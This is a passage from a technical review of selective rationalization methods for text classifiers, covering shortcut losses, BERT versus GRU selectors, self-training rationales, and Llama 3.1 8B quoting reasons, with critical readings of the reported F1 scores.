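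The ablations suggest that the shared encoder is essential. Without it, the equal-probabilities version fell to within 1.4 points of the semi-supervised baseline's rationale F1 on every dataset. Sharing an encoder also improves RNP without any annotations, as in FR, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the shortcut loss. In a cleaner test on film reviews with gold rationales for all texts, adding the shortcut loss to AT-BMC, the strongest supervised method, raised its rationale F1 from 40.2 to 43.2.

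Replacing the shortcuts improved rationales on most datasets, but on MultiRC, replacing them with similar words lowered the F1 of the equal-probabilities version from 56.2 to 42.7. Yue and colleagues found that performance on MultiRC peaked at a proportion of 15%, so their usual 25% was too high for this dataset.

The test on SST-2, which consists of concise expert reviews, measures reliance on shortcuts more directly. The unsupervised pair had scored 45.3 there and the semi-supervised pair 75.9. SSR reached 79.4 with equal probabilities and 83.5 with the imitator and similar-word replacements. The annotations again account for most of the gain, about 31 of the 38 points. Such gains may not occur everywhere, since *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes earlier results on training with human rationales as mixed. Some studies found improvements both within and across domains,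 while another found that rationales did not necessarily help on out-of-domain data.

### Are the unmarked words really shortcuts?

SSR assumes that a selected run of words outside the gold rationale is a shortcut. This can fail in both directions.

A run of words that the annotator left unmarked may still be a good reason. If an annotator marks the rude receptionist but not the forty-minute wait that follows, SSR will train the predictor to treat the wait as meaningless. This error is especially likely with the film reviews, because DeYoung and colleagues' fuller markings cover only the test reviews, while the training reviews keep the original, incomplete ones. An unmarked run may also be neutral filler that the selector picked to meet its length target, and treating that as uninformative does little harm.

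SSR can also miss real shortcuts. The comma planted at the start of each film review is one token long, so the three-word minimum would exclude it unless the selector also picked the unmarked words next to it. A lone full stop that signals the label would be missed for the same reason. A shortcut inside the gold rationale never becomes a candidate. Hotel annotators mark "dirty", for example, so comparing selections with their markings can't show that a selector picks the word even when it describes a car.

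SSR finds disagreements between a selector and an annotator. The SST-2 results suggest that enough of these disagreements are shortcuts for the method to help, but Yue and colleagues did not check what share of them are.

### Does BERT make rationales worse?

Pretrained networks understand text better than small networks trained from scratch, so they might be expected to find better reasons. The comparison in Liu and colleagues seems to show the opposite. RNP's rationale F1 for beer appearance was 48.8 with a GRU, a small recurrent network, but only 20.0 with BERT. However, they copied the BERT score from Zhang and colleagues, whose experiment differed in several ways:

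| | GRU | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average training review | 141 tokens | 89 tokens, after removing reviews over 120 |
| Penalty for broken-up selections | Yes | No |
| Random seeds | 1 | 5 |
| Precision | 69.3 | 48.7 |
| Recall | 37.6 | 11.7 |
| Rationale F1 | 48.8 | 20.0 |

The amount of selected text probably differed too. Gold words make up 19.2% of the shortened reviews, so RNP's precision of 48.7% and recall of 11.7% imply that it selected only about 5% of the text, although the target was 10%. When Zhang and colleagues added the penalty for broken-up selections, F1 rose to 25.2, and the scores imply that the model selected about 10% of the text.

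Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* by training GRUs on the same shortened aroma reviews. RNP scored 41.8 with a one-layer GRU and 32.0 with BERT. The gap was 11 points for both FR and the invariance method, and 14.5 for G-RAT. BERT did worse with all four methods, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

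Tuning could explain some of the remaining gap. Most of the BERT scores still came from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where lowering FR's learning rate to a fifth raised its F1 from 28.0 to 35.4 for aroma and from 22.4 to 31.8 for palate.

### Why BERT might select badly

Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations. The main one is that the words' representations become too similar. In each layer of BERT, every word's representation absorbs information from the other words. By the last layer, "the" and "lovely" may both mostly represent the whole review, so the selector can't easily tell which to keep. They measured how much the representations within a text vary by adding up the variance of each dimension across the text's words. In BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, the total was much smaller in the last layer than in earlier ones. This measure is imperfect because the total also falls if all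 the numbers in a layer become smaller.

Their other explanation is that BERT strengthens the correlations between aspects. They trained a GRU and a BERT classifier on appearance until both were equally good at it, then applied them to aroma and palate, where BERT did better on both. In one review with a good appearance but a poor aroma and palate, BERT classified all three correctly, while the GRU classified all three as positive. This looks more like better recognition of praise and criticism in general than a stronger correlation. That could still encourage shortcuts, because a predictor that recognises praise for the taste can use it to predict the aroma rating from the start.

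BERT also selected meaningless tokens more often. Yuan and colleagues counted a failure when the prediction was correct, the selection contained at most 20% of the gold words, and at least 30% of it was punctuation or function words such as articles and prepositions. BERT-based RNP failed on 47.7% of the aroma reviews, but many of these selections may have been normal sentences about the wrong aspect, because ordinary prose can easily contain 30% punctuation and function words. When the 30% threshold was raised to 50%, the failure rate was 12.4%.

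Their method, PLMR, uses the first seven layers of one BERT network as the selector and the remaining five as the predictor. The selector prunes words in two stages, before their representations become too similar. An additional loss compares the predictor's performance on the rationale with that on the full text. On the shortened reviews, F1 rose from RNP's 25.2 to 56.8 for appearance and from 32.0 to 64.0 for aroma. Without the additional loss, the scores were still 55.0 and 59.5, so most of the gain came from the new selector.

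On the longer reviews with their natural correlations, PLMR scored 70.0 for appearance when it selected about 10% of the text. Yuan and colleagues compare this with 23.6 for RNP, but that is the copied score, and later runs gave 60.0. PLMR's advantage is therefore closer to 10 points than 46. Using a larger network did not raise the score. BERT-large scored 88.3 and the smaller BERT scored 89.0 when both selected about 20% of the text.

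The split may also weaken RNP's main guarantee. If the predictor's layers take the output of the selector's layers as input, the representation of each kept word already contains information from words that the selector later drops.

### One network that explains itself

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, go further and use a single pretrained network for both tasks. It reads the full text once and outputs label probabilities together with a score between 0 and 1 for each word and class. Training has three parts:

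1. The network learns to classify the full text in the ordinary way.
2. For the correct class, it creates two altered texts. One fades out the words with low scores by blending them with an uninformative filler, and the other fades out the words with high scores.
3. The same network classifies both altered texts. The word scores improve if it recognises the class in the text that keeps the high-scoring words, and gives the class a low probability in the other.

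The altered texts train only the word scores, never the classification. The classifier therefore doesn't learn what the selections mean, so the selector can't develop cues for it as it can in RNP. This also prevents interlocking. The smooth blending avoids random draws, and each word's score raises or lowers its neighbours' scores, which favours long phrases.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on film reviews and on INAS, a set of scientific abstracts labelled with ten hypotheses about invasive species. To compute rationale F1, they selected as many words as the annotators had marked.

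| Method | Film reviews: label F1 | Film reviews: rationale F1 | INAS: label F1 | INAS: rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | – | 31.2 | – | 22.2 |
| RNP | 93.0 | 50.8 | 75.3 | 27.0 |
| Three-player | 95.5 | 46.5 | 70.3 | 28.6 |
| Self-training | 97.5 | 54.4 | 77.7 | 41.6 |
| Trained on gold rationales | 98.0 | 62.6 | 73.0 | 50.9 |

The gain is modest on film reviews but large on INAS, partly because an abstract can support several hypotheses and the new method gives each its own rationale. The method also had the best comprehensiveness on both datasets, but this is not an independent test because the method trains the word scores for nearly the same property.

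This method also loses the guarantee that dropped words didn't affect the prediction, because the classifier always reads the full text. The rationale explains the classifier, which makes it closer to the post-hoc tools that RNP was meant to replace. The method doesn't protect against dataset shortcuts either. A classifier trained on full reviews learns that a lukewarm reception predicts a bad film. A remark about the reception must then score highly, or the text without the high-scoring words would still reveal the label. The scores would at least accurately show what the classifier relies on. Brinner and Zarrieß note that the rationales may not match people's when the model's reasoning differs from theirs.

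### Asking a large language model for the reasons

Another option is to have a general language model quote the reasons. Liu and colleagues compared their small recurrent networks with Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version on the labels alone and gave the other only two worked examples, each with its label and rationale. The table shows rationale F1, with the small networks selecting about 10% of the text.

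| Data | RNP | FR with attacker | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.7 | 60.2 | 15.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 20.6 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.6 | 50.4 | 16.4 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 57.3 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.7 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 41.1 |

Fine-tuned Llama was clearly better than FR with the attacker on hotel service but clearly worse on three other datasets, and even plain RNP beat Llama on aroma and palate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Liu and colleagues didn't control how much text Llama quoted. On hotel service, 77.3% of the words Llama quoted were gold, against 47.7% for FR with the attacker, but Llama found a smaller share of the gold words.

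Some of Llama's errors came from misunderstanding the task. In one case, it should have explained a rating for appearance but gave an overall verdict on the beer, quoting "a very nice balance of the two styles". It was given only two examples, so it can't have learned this from correlations in the beer ratings. It also often failed to state a label, in about half of the responses on some hotel data, so the paper reports no accuracy for it. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the models available in 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

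A stronger model would not restore RNP's guarantee either. A language model reads the whole review before it quotes anything, so the quoted words may not be the ones that determined its answer. In the test by Puli and colleagues, Llama 3 usually left out the sentence that determined which adjective mattered.

Language models can also check rationales that another model selected. Yue and colleagues had ChatGPT rate selections from film reviews for usefulness, completeness and fluency, and it ranked SSR first on all three, as human raters did. But the instructions define a useful rationale as one that helps the rater get the correct label. A mention of a lukewarm response on review sites helps the rater do that, so a shortcut could earn a high rating.

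Two projects from 2026 look for wrong reasons more directly, though neither evaluates extracted rationales. *R-Align* (2026) studies language models that judge other models' answers and write out their reasoning. It compares this reasoning with reference judgements and counts cases of "spurious correctness", where the verdict is right but the reasoning is flawed. Judges with many such cases did more harm when other models trained on their verdicts, and training the judges on the reference reasoning improved the results. The comparison detects flawed reasoning but doesn't test whether a dataset shortcut caused the verdict.

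*UNMASK* tests for shortcuts and needs no gold rationales to find candidates. A language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. It also writes each pattern as a short expression that a program can evaluate as true or false for any text. Such an expression could describe a comma at the start of a review, a pattern that SSR's three-word minimum would usually exclude. One could run the same expressions on a selector's output to count how often it picks each pattern, but *UNMASK* applies them only to ordinary text classifiers.
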